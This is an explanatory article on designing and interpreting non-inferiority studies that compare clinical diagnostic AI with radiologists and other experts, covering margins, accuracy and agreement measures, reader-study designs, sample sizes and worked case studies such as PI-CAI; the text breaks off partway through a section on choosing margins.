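# Non-inferiority testing of clinical AI against human experts: study design, margins and expert labels as ground truth

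## What a non-inferiority claim says

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test researchers use to show that a new method is not worse than an established one by more than a set amount. They fix this amount, called the margin and written Δ (delta), before seeing the results. The test comes from drug trials, where giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so a company compares its drug with one that already works. Researchers now also use it to compare clinical AI, which is software that reads scans, heart tracings or other patient data, usually with a doctor.

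*AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. It tested Pi, a commercial program that scores each patient from 1 to 5 for the risk of clinically significant cancer, on MRI scans of 252 patients from six UK hospitals. Radiologists had already reported the same scans in routine care, with the support of colleagues from other specialties. The researchers judged both the program and the radiologists mainly against biopsy results.

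Any study of this kind has an AI, a comparator and a reference standard. The AI here was Pi, which was standalone, meaning that nobody corrected its output before the researchers scored it. The comparator, the human performance against which the team measured Pi, was the radiologists' original reports. The reference standard, which many papers call "ground truth", is what both sides are scored against, and in this study it was biopsy results. But 115 of the patients had no biopsy because their scans had looked clear to the radiologists, and the researchers counted all of them as free of significant cancer. For those patients, the radiologists' opinion was part of the reference standard used to score them.

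Pi scored slightly below the radiologists. The team still reported a success because the shortfall was smaller than the maximum it had set beforehand.

### Why the question comes up for AI

The argument for tolerating some loss of accuracy in a non-inferiority test is that an AI might offer other benefits. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) compared an AI with 62 radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, and gave rising workload and dependence on experienced readers as two reasons for wanting such systems. Drug regulators reason similarly. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a modest loss of efficacy may be acceptable when a drug has a meaningful advantage elsewhere, such as in safety or convenience.

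The size of AI's advantage remains uncertain. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of AI that classifies chest X-rays without a doctor, found one study of cost and one of speed. Costs fell by 43.7% over five months in the first study, and the AI's turnaround was on average 819 minutes (nearly 14 hours) shorter than the radiologists' in the second. For prostate MRI, *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports a 32% drop in radiology workload across 1,978 consecutive examinations, though the system was a decision aid, not a standalone AI.

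People may also accept one kind of loss and refuse another. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* allowed 5 or 10 extra false alarms per 100 patients without significant cancer, and so more biopsies, if that freed radiologists' time. It set no margin for missed cancers, because any margin would have meant agreeing in advance to miss more of them.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

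Missed cancers and false alarms are measured separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. (A reader is anyone who interprets an image, recording or text in a study.) *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* shows why a study needs both. It covers 100 mammography cases with biopsy results, 61 with cancer and 39 without. The chatbot flagged 58 of the 61 cancers, a sensitivity of 95.1%, while the radiologists flagged 50, or 82.0%. The chatbot also flagged 35 of the 39 cases without cancer, so its specificity was 10.3%, compared with 56.4% for the radiologists. Because the chatbot flagged 93 of the 100 cases, it could miss few cancers, and it would have looked like the better reader on sensitivity alone.

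Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, the score at which a result counts as positive. When Giganti and colleagues lowered Pi's threshold from 3.5 to 2.5, its sensitivity rose from 95% to 99% and its specificity fell from 67% to 31%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the plot in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the patient with cancer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC summarises the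 whole curve, it includes thresholds no clinic would use.

Kappa (κ) measures something else, namely how far readers agree with one another. It matters here because the reference standard is often the opinion of experts. Raw agreement flatters readers, since two people who label cases at random will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

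A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that, according to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*.

Cohen's kappa is the version for two readers. Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans. Both call 20 abnormal, both call 60 normal, and they disagree on the other 20, with each radiologist calling ten of those abnormal. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each radiologist calls 30% of scans abnormal, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

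Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers by counting agreeing pairs. Suppose three readers label four scans. All three call the first abnormal, two call the second abnormal, and all three call the last two normal. Only one of the three pairs agrees on the second scan, so average agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.83. Five of the twelve labels are "abnormal", so chance agreement is (5/12)² + (7/12)² = 0.51 and kappa is 0.66. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this version for a panel of five emergency specialists whose majority vote served as the reference standard. A high kappa does not show that a panel is right, because specialists who make the same mistakes also agree with each other.

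### The hypotheses and the decision rule

In an ordinary significance test the null hypothesis, the position researchers hold until the data force them off it, is that two methods do not differ. A non-inferiority test starts from a less friendly presumption, that the AI is worse than the humans by the whole margin or more:

- Null hypothesis: AI − human ≤ −Δ
- Alternative hypothesis: AI − human > −Δ

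"AI" and "human" stand for the performance of each on the chosen measure, where higher is better. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug makers, reverses the subtraction, so the comparator minus the new drug must be below the margin, but the test is the same.

To decide between the hypotheses, researchers compute a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. If the lower end of the interval is above −Δ, researchers reject the null hypothesis and declare the AI non-inferior. An AI that is truly worse by Δ or more has at most a 2.5% chance of passing this test, and it reaches that maximum when it is worse by exactly Δ.

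Whether an AI passes can depend on the choice of Δ. In an invented example, a study finds that the AI's sensitivity is 2 percentage points below the radiologists', with an interval from −4.5 to +0.5. The AI passes with a margin of 5 points, because the whole interval lies above −5, but fails with a margin of 3 points, because the interval includes losses greater than 3 points. A test statistic gives the same results. The interval extends 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 2.5 / 1.96, or about 1.28 points. To pass, the estimate must lie more than 1.96 standard errors above −Δ. It lies 3 points (2.35 standard errors) above −5, but only 1 point (0.78 standard errors) above −3.

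Researchers have to fix the margin in advance, because anyone who has already seen the −4.5 can pick a margin of 5. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing the margin afterwards for the same reason. Researchers also have to justify the margin on clinical grounds, and sometimes on statistical ones.

Giganti and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 on the AUC. Pi's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.95, a difference of −0.04. The lower end of the confidence interval was −0.078, which is within the margin, so Pi passed. It would have failed under the margin of 0.05 that Saha and colleagues chose for their own prostate MRI study. Giganti and colleagues conclude that Pi "matches the performance" of the radiologists, but the test does not support a claim that strong, because the data are compatible with a loss of almost 0.08.

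A verdict also applies only to the measure tested. Choi and colleagues tested an AI for detecting a dangerous type of heart attack in electrocardiograms (ECGs), with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. The AI's sensitivity was far higher than the emergency physicians' (96.7% against 68.3%), but its specificity was lower (75.9% against 84.5%), a difference of −8.6 points. Because that estimate is already below −5, the lower end of any confidence interval around it is too, so the AI cannot be shown to be non-inferior on specificity.

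In AI papers, a non-inferiority claim means that the new method is worse than the comparator by no more than a clinically acceptable amount. This corresponds to what the European Medicines Agency calls relative efficacy. Drug companies often run non-inferiority trials to show indirectly that their product beats a placebo, which has no equivalent in AI studies. The FDA warns that a drug can pass such a trial without being nearly as effective as the comparator.

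### Superiority, equivalence and "no significant difference"

The same confidence interval can support several other claims, and papers on clinical AI do not always distinguish them. Superiority means the whole interval lies above zero. Equivalence means the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ, so the AI is neither much worse nor much better. The usual procedure for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, one against each bound (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero. The intervals below are invented and use a margin of 5 points.

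| AI minus human, in points (95% interval) | Non-inferior | Superior | Equivalent | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (−4.5 to +0.5) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| +4 (+1 to +7) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| +3 (−2 to +8) | Yes | No | No | No |
| −3 (−4.5 to −1.5) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, AI worse |
| −2 (−12 to +8) | No | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, the AI is statistically worse than the humans but still non-inferior, because the confidence interval excludes both zero loss and a loss of 5 points or more. The FDA lists this among the possible outcomes of a trial. *Determining the sample size required* (Sayers, Crowther and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from hip and knee implants. A device with a failure rate of 5.5%, and an interval from 5.25% to 5.75%, is statistically worse than a benchmark of 5% but non-inferior under a margin of 1 point.

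A study can test for non-inferiority first and then superiority if the researchers plan this in advance, as Saha and colleagues did. Their AI had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.86 for the 62 radiologists, and the lower end of the interval for the difference was +0.02, above both the non-inferiority margin of −0.05 and zero. According to the European Medicines Agency, it is rarely acceptable to change a superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial once it has started, partly because the switch is often an attempt to rescue a failed trial.

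The last row of the table causes the most trouble. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) points out that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

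A small study of an AI can easily produce a non-significant difference. Suppose radiologists find 45 of 50 cancers (90%) and an AI finds 41 of another 50 (82%). The interval for the difference runs from about −21.5 to +5.5 points. Because it includes zero, the difference is not significant, yet the AI might be missing an extra fifth of all cancers. With the same percentages and 1,000 cancers in each group, the interval would shrink to roughly −11 to −5 points, and the AI would be plainly worse. A team that hopes to find no significant difference therefore benefits from having fewer patients, but showing non-inferiority requires more.

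Studies of AI still make this mistake. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*, a study of dog and cat X-rays, the comparison with the best radiologist gave p = 0.0561, and the researchers concluded that the software was "no less accurate than any radiologist". A p-value that close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 is, if anything, weak evidence that the two did differ. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* calls AUCs of 0.763 and 0.739 comparable because P = .28. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.022, so the true gap could be nearly 0.07. Without a margin, there is no way to tell whether a gap that large is acceptable.

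A non-significant difference and non-inferiority can occur together. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer*, three radiologists read the scans of 105 men, once from a shorter MRI protocol with AI-assisted image processing and once from the full protocol. The AUC was 0.03 higher with the AI-assisted scans (interval −0.03 to 0.08, p = 0.37). The claim of non-inferiority depends not on the p-value but on the lower limit of the interval, which is above the study's margin of −0.05.

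Narrower margins require larger studies. Sayers and colleagues calculate that if a device's true failure rate equals the 5% benchmark, a study with a margin of 3 percentage points needs 203 people for a 50% chance of passing and 555 for a 90% chance. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so by their formula a 1-point margin needs about 5,000 people for a 90% chance.

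## Which humans the AI is compared with, and how the study is built

A claim that an AI is non-inferior to experts means little unless the study specifies which experts and what job the AI is doing. The comparator can be the average performance of a panel, a single reader, the best reader, a pair of readers, or the reports a hospital produced in routine care, and the same AI can be non-inferior to one of these and worse than another.

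### The average reader and the best reader

*Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) compared Transpara, a commercial AI, with 101 radiologists. It pooled nine earlier studies in which the radiologists had made 28,296 interpretations of 2,652 mammography exams, 653 of them with cancer, and ran the AI on the same exams. The non-inferiority margin was 0.05 on the AUC. The AI's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the AI was non-inferior to the average radiologist but narrowly missed superiority.

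Individual radiologists varied widely around that average. The AI had a higher AUC than 62 of the 101, but the best radiologists outperformed it in every dataset, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists*, possibly because the radiologists had extra information for most cases, such as earlier mammograms. All 48 European readers were breast specialists, while the 53 Americans were an equal mix of breast imagers and general radiologists. The pooled average therefore doesn't show whether the AI would match the readers at a clinic staffed only by specialists.

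If researchers score every reader and then compare the AI with the best one, the comparison is biased against the AI, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose ten radiologists would each find 85% of cancers in the long run, and each reads a different set of 50 cancers. The top scorer will find about 92% on average. An AI that also finds 85% in the long run would then look about 7 points worse than the "best radiologist", even though the two are equally good. To avoid this, researchers can name the reader in advance, or choose the reader on one set of cases and run the comparison on another.

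Many studies average the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately, which makes the readers look worse than they are and can make their average too easy for an AI to match, as *Docs are ROCs* (2020) explains. In an invented example, two equally skilled radiologists use different thresholds. One has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69%, and the other has 69% and 93%, so both measures average 81%. Both radiologists' results lie on the same ROC curve, which bows upwards and passes through a sensitivity of 87% at a specificity of 81%. At that specificity, an AI with exactly their skill would appear 6 points more sensitive than their average, which is more than a typical margin. *Docs are ROCs* recommends fitting a summary curve to the readers' results instead, as researchers do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test.

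Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration. An AI that matches one of the two readers may still perform worse than the pair. Routine practice is another standard of comparison, in which the radiologist who wrote the original report could look up the patient's history and ask a colleague.

### What the AI does in the study

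Researchers can test an AI alone, as one of two readers, or as an aid to a human who makes the decision. Results for one role don't carry over to the others. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, radiologists read prostate scans with and without help from an AI. According to Anindo Saha of Radboud University Medical Center, in UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025), the AI alone did best, followed by radiologists with the AI and then radiologists without it. Testing only the standalone AI would have overstated what patients gain when a radiologist makes the final decision.

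The AI can also handle only some of the cases, for example by discharging patients whose scans it classifies as clear with high confidence, sending obvious cancers straight to a urologist, and leaving the rest to a radiologist. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this arrangement for mammography, using a later version of Transpara and the sixth-best of 12 radiologists. The AI was far better than that radiologist, and every combination modelled did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone. When the two are closer in skill, a combination can outperform both.

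The role also determines how much damage a bad AI can do. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, using spinal X-rays from a drug trial. Normally two radiologists score each patient's spinal damage, with arbitration if they disagree. The team tried an AI as an independent reader, which replaced one radiologist and whose score counted towards the result, and as a supporting reader, whose score only determined whether to call in a second radiologist. With a properly trained AI, the average damage score was about 10 under all three arrangements. When the team substituted a program that guessed at random, the average rose to 18.90 with the program as an independent reader. With it as a supporting reader, the estimates remained reliable because the random scores kept triggering a second human reading, although this lost the saving in radiologists'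 time.

### Four study designs

Most evidence comes from laboratory reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of old cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual precautions. Readers don't know who has the disease or how common it is in the set, they see the cases in random order, and if they read a case twice, the readings are often at least a month apart so that they forget the first. Disease is usually far more common in the set than in a clinic. In the 101-radiologist study, a quarter of the exams showed cancer, about 40 times the rate in a screening programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 people.

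Enrichment makes a study affordable, but radiologists may read differently when cancer is common and no patient depends on the answer. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found that 34 of 51 such studies had applied extra selection criteria, and 11 of those 34 had preselected difficult cases. In 37 of the 51 studies, readers had no clinical information about individual patients. A laboratory study can show how well an AI and readers separate diseased from healthy cases when both work from the images, but not how either would perform in a clinic.

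Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. An AI can miss a tumour but still flag the correct breast because of a harmless spot elsewhere in it. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) therefore assessed a commercial AI and 1,258 trained readers both by breast and by lesion location.

An easier way to get realistic cases is to run the AI on old scans and compare its output with the recorded decisions. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* did this for 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, comparing the AI with the first of the two radiologists to read each one. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the first readers' sensitivity. The AI then flagged 1,292 of the 2,033 cancers and the first readers flagged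 1,291, but the AI caught 86 fewer of the cancers that the screening programme had detected and 87 more of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening recorded as normal.

Researchers can't tell from this design what would have happened if doctors had acted on the AI's output. When the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody called her back for tests. If she had a slow-growing cancer that went undetected during the 24 months of follow-up, the researchers counted the AI's correct answer as a false alarm. The comparison therefore favors the recorded decisions, because they determined who had further tests.

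A paired prospective study can remove much of this advantage. The AI and the radiologist both assess each new patient, and doctors follow up a suspicion raised by either. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, worked this way. In prostate MRI, *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes PARADIGM, an international non-inferiority study designed to recruit 500 men and compare the AI with radiologists on the same patients. *Detection of ISUP ≥2 prostate cancers using multiparametric MRI* (Rouvière, Souchon and colleagues, 2022) sets out a similar prospective test at several hospitals. But if doctors act on both readings, a paired study can't show how patients would have fared with only one of them.

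A randomised trial assigns some patients to a pathway with AI and others to the usual one. MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,915 participants, compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading in this way (Epocrates, *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial*, 2026). A randomised trial tests the whole pathway, including how radiologists respond to the AI, so it can't isolate the accuracy of the software. It is also the largest and slowest design.

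### Paired data and discordant cases

When the AI and the human read the same patients, only the patients on whom they disagree affect the difference between them. Here is an invented study of 200 patients with cancer:

| | Human finds it | Human misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds it | 150 | 12 |
| AI misses it | 18 | 20 |

The human finds 168 cancers (84%) and the AI finds 162 (81%). The 170 cases on which they agree cancel out, which leaves a difference of (12 − 18) / 200, or −3 points. The 30 discordant cases, 15% of the total, also determine most of the uncertainty:

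standard error = √[(d − D²) / n]

Here d is the discordant share (0.15), D is the observed difference (−0.03) and n is the number of cancers (200). The standard error is 2.7 points and the 95% interval runs from −8.4 to +2.4, so the AI does not show non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points. Treating the two sets of readings as if they came from separate groups of patients would give a wider interval, from −10.4 to +4.4.

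McNemar's test, a common method for paired data, also uses the discordant cases, but it only tests for a difference, so it can't establish non-inferiority. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* used it on a group of patients that included 830 with significant cancer. The AI found 91.3% of these cancers and the radiologists 96.0%, a statistically significant difference. The AI would also have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. By the formula above, the lower end of the interval would be about −6 points even if the AI had found no cancer that the radiologists missed, which would make the discordant share as small as possible.

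### How many patients a study needs

The discordant share is also the main ingredient in the sample size. For a paired comparison of sensitivity, the number of diseased cases is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (d − δ²) / (Δ + δ)²

In this formula, δ is the true difference, AI minus human. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 2.5% risk of wrongly passing an AI (a one-sided α of 0.025). The 1.28 corresponds to 90% power, which is the chance of passing if the assumptions are right. With 15% discordant pairs, no true difference and a margin of 5 points, n is 10.5 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 630.

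That is 630 people with the disease. In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 people, researchers would have to screen about 105,000 people to find them. The table shows how the numbers change under different assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Discordant pairs | True difference (points) | Margin (points) | Diseased cases | People screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 5 | 630 | 105,000 |
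| 15% | 0 | 2.5 | 2,520 | 420,000 |
| 15% | −1 | 5 | 985 | 164,000 |
| 15% | +1 | 5 | 440 | 73,000 |
| 25% | 0 | 5 | 1,050 | 175,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed, and a true shortfall of one percentage point, which few clinicians would notice, increases it by more than half. The discordant share is hard to predict, and two readers with the same sensitivity can still disagree often. In the Danish study, the AI and the first readers disagreed on at least 173 of the 2,033 cancers (8.5%), although the total numbers they detected differed by one.

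A randomised trial loses the benefit of pairing. If both pathways have a sensitivity of 85%, a trial with the same margin and power needs about 1,070 cancers in each group, or roughly 357,000 people screened in total.

### Why readers are a sample too

These calculations treat the human readers' performance as fixed, which is reasonable if the claim concerns one particular radiologist. But most papers make claims about radiologists in general, so the panel is a sample, just as the patients are, and another panel would have given a different average. Statisticians call a study with several readers and many cases a multi-reader multi-case study. In a fully crossed design, every reader reads every case, while in a split-plot design, each group of readers reads its own share of the cases.

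The standard analysis is the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which Stephen Hillis later modified. Researchers first calculate an AUC for each reader. They then estimate how much those AUCs would vary with a different set of cases, and how far they would rise and fall together because the readers share the same cases. An analysis of variance combines this with the differences among readers. For one AI against J readers in a fully crossed study, the variance of the difference in AUC can be written as:

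V(AI) + S/J + [V(reader) + (J − 1) × C1] / J − 2 × C2

V(AI) and V(reader) are the variances due to the choice of cases, for the AI and for a single reader. C1 is the covariance between two readers' AUCs, and C2 is the covariance between the AI's AUC and a reader's. S is the variance in true skill among readers, and leaving it out is a mistake.

Suppose a study has five radiologists and the AI's AUC is 0.01 below their average. Suppose also that the true AUCs of radiologists have a standard deviation of 0.04, so S is 0.0016, that V(AI) and V(reader) are each 0.0004, and that both covariances are 0.00016. If the researchers ignore S, the standard error is 0.017 and the lower end of the 95% interval is about −0.043, so the AI passes with a margin of 0.05. If they include S, the standard error is 0.025 and the lower end is about −0.058, so the AI fails. It would fail by more with the method's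 usual t-distribution, which widens the interval when there are few readers.

More cases would not solve this, because with five readers the term S/J alone keeps the standard error above 0.018, regardless of the number of cases. With 20 readers and the same cases, the lower end of the interval would be about −0.046 and the AI would pass.

Many studies have few readers. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes the typical radiology study as having 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with disease and 25 to 100 without. The systematic review of multi-reader studies found a median of six readers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) presents standalone software that calculates how many readers and cases this type of analysis needs, so a team can weigh extra readers against extra cases before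 it starts.

### PI-CAI: one AI and two comparators

The PI-CAI study of prostate MRI, which Saha and colleagues published in 2024, compared one AI with both a panel of radiologists and routine practice. The panel's 62 radiologists, from 20 countries, made 6,174 readings of 400 scans, a third of which came from men with clinically significant cancer. They rated suspicion of cancer from 1 to 5 on PI-RADS, the standard scale for prostate MRI. They had the same information as the AI plus an extra set of scans taken with a contrast agent, but they had no patient history and could not consult colleagues. The comparison with routine practice used the original hospital reports on 1,000 scans, including those 400.

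The AI's AUC was superior to the panel's. The team had planned a multi-reader analysis so that the result would apply to new radiologists as well as new patients. They also reported that the AI gave half as many false positives as the panel at the panel's average sensitivity of 89.4%. That comparison may overstate the AI's advantage because it uses averaged sensitivity and specificity, which *Docs are ROCs* warns against. The AUC comparison doesn't have this problem.

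The hospital reports were much harder to match than the panel. They had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 69.0%, while the panel had 89.4% and 57.7% on its 400 scans. Access to patients' history and to colleagues probably explains some of the gap. The reports also had an advantage because they had guided the choice of biopsies, though following patients for at least three years reduced this advantage.

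At the same sensitivity as the hospital reports, the AI's specificity was 68.9%, which was 0.1 percentage points lower. The lower end of the interval for the difference was −0.04, inside the margin of −0.05. The AI passed under the usual rule, yet the team wrote that non-inferiority was "not confirmed". The protocol, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI* (Saha, Twilt and colleagues, 2022), probably explains why. For the comparison with the panel, it required the AI to score higher than the radiologists as well as fall within the margin. If the team applied the same condition to the hospital reports, the AI failed by that 0.1 points. Saha told UroToday that the difference amounted to one extra false positive.

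The extra condition defeats the purpose of a margin, because an AI exactly as good as its comparator would fail it about half the time, however large the study. *PI-CAI Challenge*, a journal club discussion (Sayyid and Klaassen, 2024), described the same result as non-inferiority to routine practice, which is correct by the ordinary definition.

### The external validation of 2026

All the PI-CAI scans came from the Netherlands and Norway. In October 2026 the team published SCARLET-1, a test of a newer version of the AI on men from elsewhere. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 for 476 men with suspected cancer in the international PRIME study, 0.89 for 1,108 men in a screening study in Stockholm, and 0.84 for 390 men in one in London.

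The protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), uses agreement with the final diagnosis as the main test instead of non-inferiority. It does so because between 33% and 67% of the men in each group had no biopsy, as their scans looked clear, so nobody could say whether an AI that flagged them was right. The final diagnosis came from a biopsy or, without one, from at least two expert radiologists. The AI would pass if the lower end of the interval for its agreement was no more than 5 points below the agreement expected of a randomly chosen radiologist.

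The AI agreed with the final diagnosis in 83% of the PRIME cases, against 67.4% for radiologists, and in 87.7% of the London cases, against 72.8%. Hall describes this as a comparison with unassisted radiologists, but the radiologists' figures almost exactly match the protocol's benchmarks of 67.5% and 73.0%. The team derived those benchmarks from the PI-CAI panel, whose radiologists had read other men's scans. The panel had agreed with the diagnosis in 89.5% of men with significant cancer and 58.1% of men without it. About 30% of the men in PRIME had significant cancer, so the benchmark for PRIME is 0.30 × 89.5 + 0.70 × 58.1 = 67.5%.

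The bar for PRIME was also low, since the lower end of the AI's interval only had to exceed 62.5%. A program that declared every man free of significant cancer would agree with the diagnosis in about 70% of cases, with a lower end near 66%, and would pass. In London, where only about 4% of the men had significant cancer, the same program would score 96%, well above the AI. Measuring agreement this way penalises radiologists for accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. The team instead chose the AI's threshold for overall balance. In the protocol's simulation, a mediocre AI with an AUC of 0.75 reaches 70.0% agreement at such a threshold, while a nearly perfect one held to the radiologists' specificity reaches 69.9%.

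The AUCs are better evidence that the AI works outside the hospitals that supplied the data for its first test, but they depend on assumptions about the men without biopsies. The protocol starts from a 3% chance of significant cancer in each of these men and adjusts it for age and blood test results.

The screening results varied by city. In Stockholm, at a stricter threshold, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many significant cancers as the radiologists, with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The researchers recommend that hospitals test the AI on their own patients before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

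## How the margin is chosen

In several of the studies above, whether the AI passed depended on the size of the margin. Drug regulators have detailed rules for choosing a margin, but only part of their reasoning applies to diagnosis. Researchers who test AI often reuse a margin from an earlier study.

### The two justifications in drug trials

The FDA distinguishes two limits on a margin, M1 and M2. M1 is the comparator's entire effect over a placebo, so a new drug that falls short of the comparator by less than M1 is still better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of effect that is clinically acceptable, which is a matter of medical judgement. M2 can never be larger than M1 and is usually smaller.

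Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, so researchers have to estimate M1 from older trials that had one. In an example from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the 95% confidence interval for the comparator's advantage over placebo runs from 10 to 16. A cautious researcher takes the lower end, 10, as M1. With a margin of 4, a drug that passes preserves at least (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%, of the comparator's benefit.

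Suppose a new trial finds that the new drug is 2 units worse than this comparator, with a standard error of 1. The interval for the difference extends down to −3.96, just inside the margin. Under the fixed-margin method, even if the comparator's advantage over placebo is only 10 units and the new drug is 3.96 units worse than the comparator, the new drug still beats placebo by about 6 units. The synthesis method instead combines the old and new trials in one calculation. It puts the lower limit of the new drug's advantage over placebo at about 7.4 units, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. The synthesis method is less cautious, and it produces no margin in clinical units that a doctor could judge.

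Both methods depend on the constancy assumption, that the comparator works as well now as in the older trials. The FDA's example is ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Doctors now also prescribe other drugs, such as beta blockers, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much. If the comparator's effect in the EMA's example had shrunk from 10 to 3, a drug could meet the margin of 4 and still be worse than a placebo. The EMA therefore expects companies to choose a margin that preserves clearly more than 0% of the effect.

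The FDA used this approach for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In older trials the comparator, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. Trials of any new drug of this kind had to rule out losing more than half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points, or 105 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. Reteplase met this margin and was approved.

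When a trial aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one, the EMA also asks for a clinical justification. Researchers should look at which differences earlier trials treated as irrelevant, and consult experts or patient representatives where evidence is sparse. The EMA expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than the "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest change that matters to patients. Preserving 60% of the benefit is not enough, because if the old treatment is much better than placebo, losing 40% of that benefit could still be unacceptable. The EMA's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) goes further and rejects margins defined as a proportion of the comparator's effect. The newer guideline has not yet replaced it. Consultation closed on 31 May 2026, but the EMA still lists the newer guideline as a draft.

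The draft also advises researchers to admit when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a clinically relevant loss, rather than pick an "arbitrary achievable margin". The 2005 guideline likewise states that the size of a clinically important difference does not change with the size of the study. The draft also warns researchers not to widen a margin at the planning stage on the assumption that the new treatment will be safer or more convenient. They should demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and regulators can then weigh it against any loss of efficacy.

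### What takes the place of a placebo in diagnosis

A diagnostic study has no placebo arm. The natural equivalent is an uninformative test, whose result is unrelated to whether the patient has the disease, such as a program that flags patients at random. Such a test has an AUC of 0.5 and flags the same share of sick and healthy people, so its sensitivity equals 1 minus its specificity.

M1 is much easier to find here than in a drug trial, because the uninformative test's performance can be calculated and researchers measure the comparator against the reference standard within the study. They don't have to assume that an effect from older trials still holds. In Giganti and colleagues' prostate study, for example, the radiologists' AUC of 0.95 was 0.45 above chance, so the margin of 0.10 preserved 78% of their advantage over an uninformative test.

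But M1 is a poor guide to what is acceptable, as breast screening shows. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's mammography AI with the first radiologist or other trained reader to assess each of 115,973 women in the UK. The first readers had a specificity of 95.2% and a sensitivity of 43.7%. The sensitivity is low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, including many that may not have been visible at the time.

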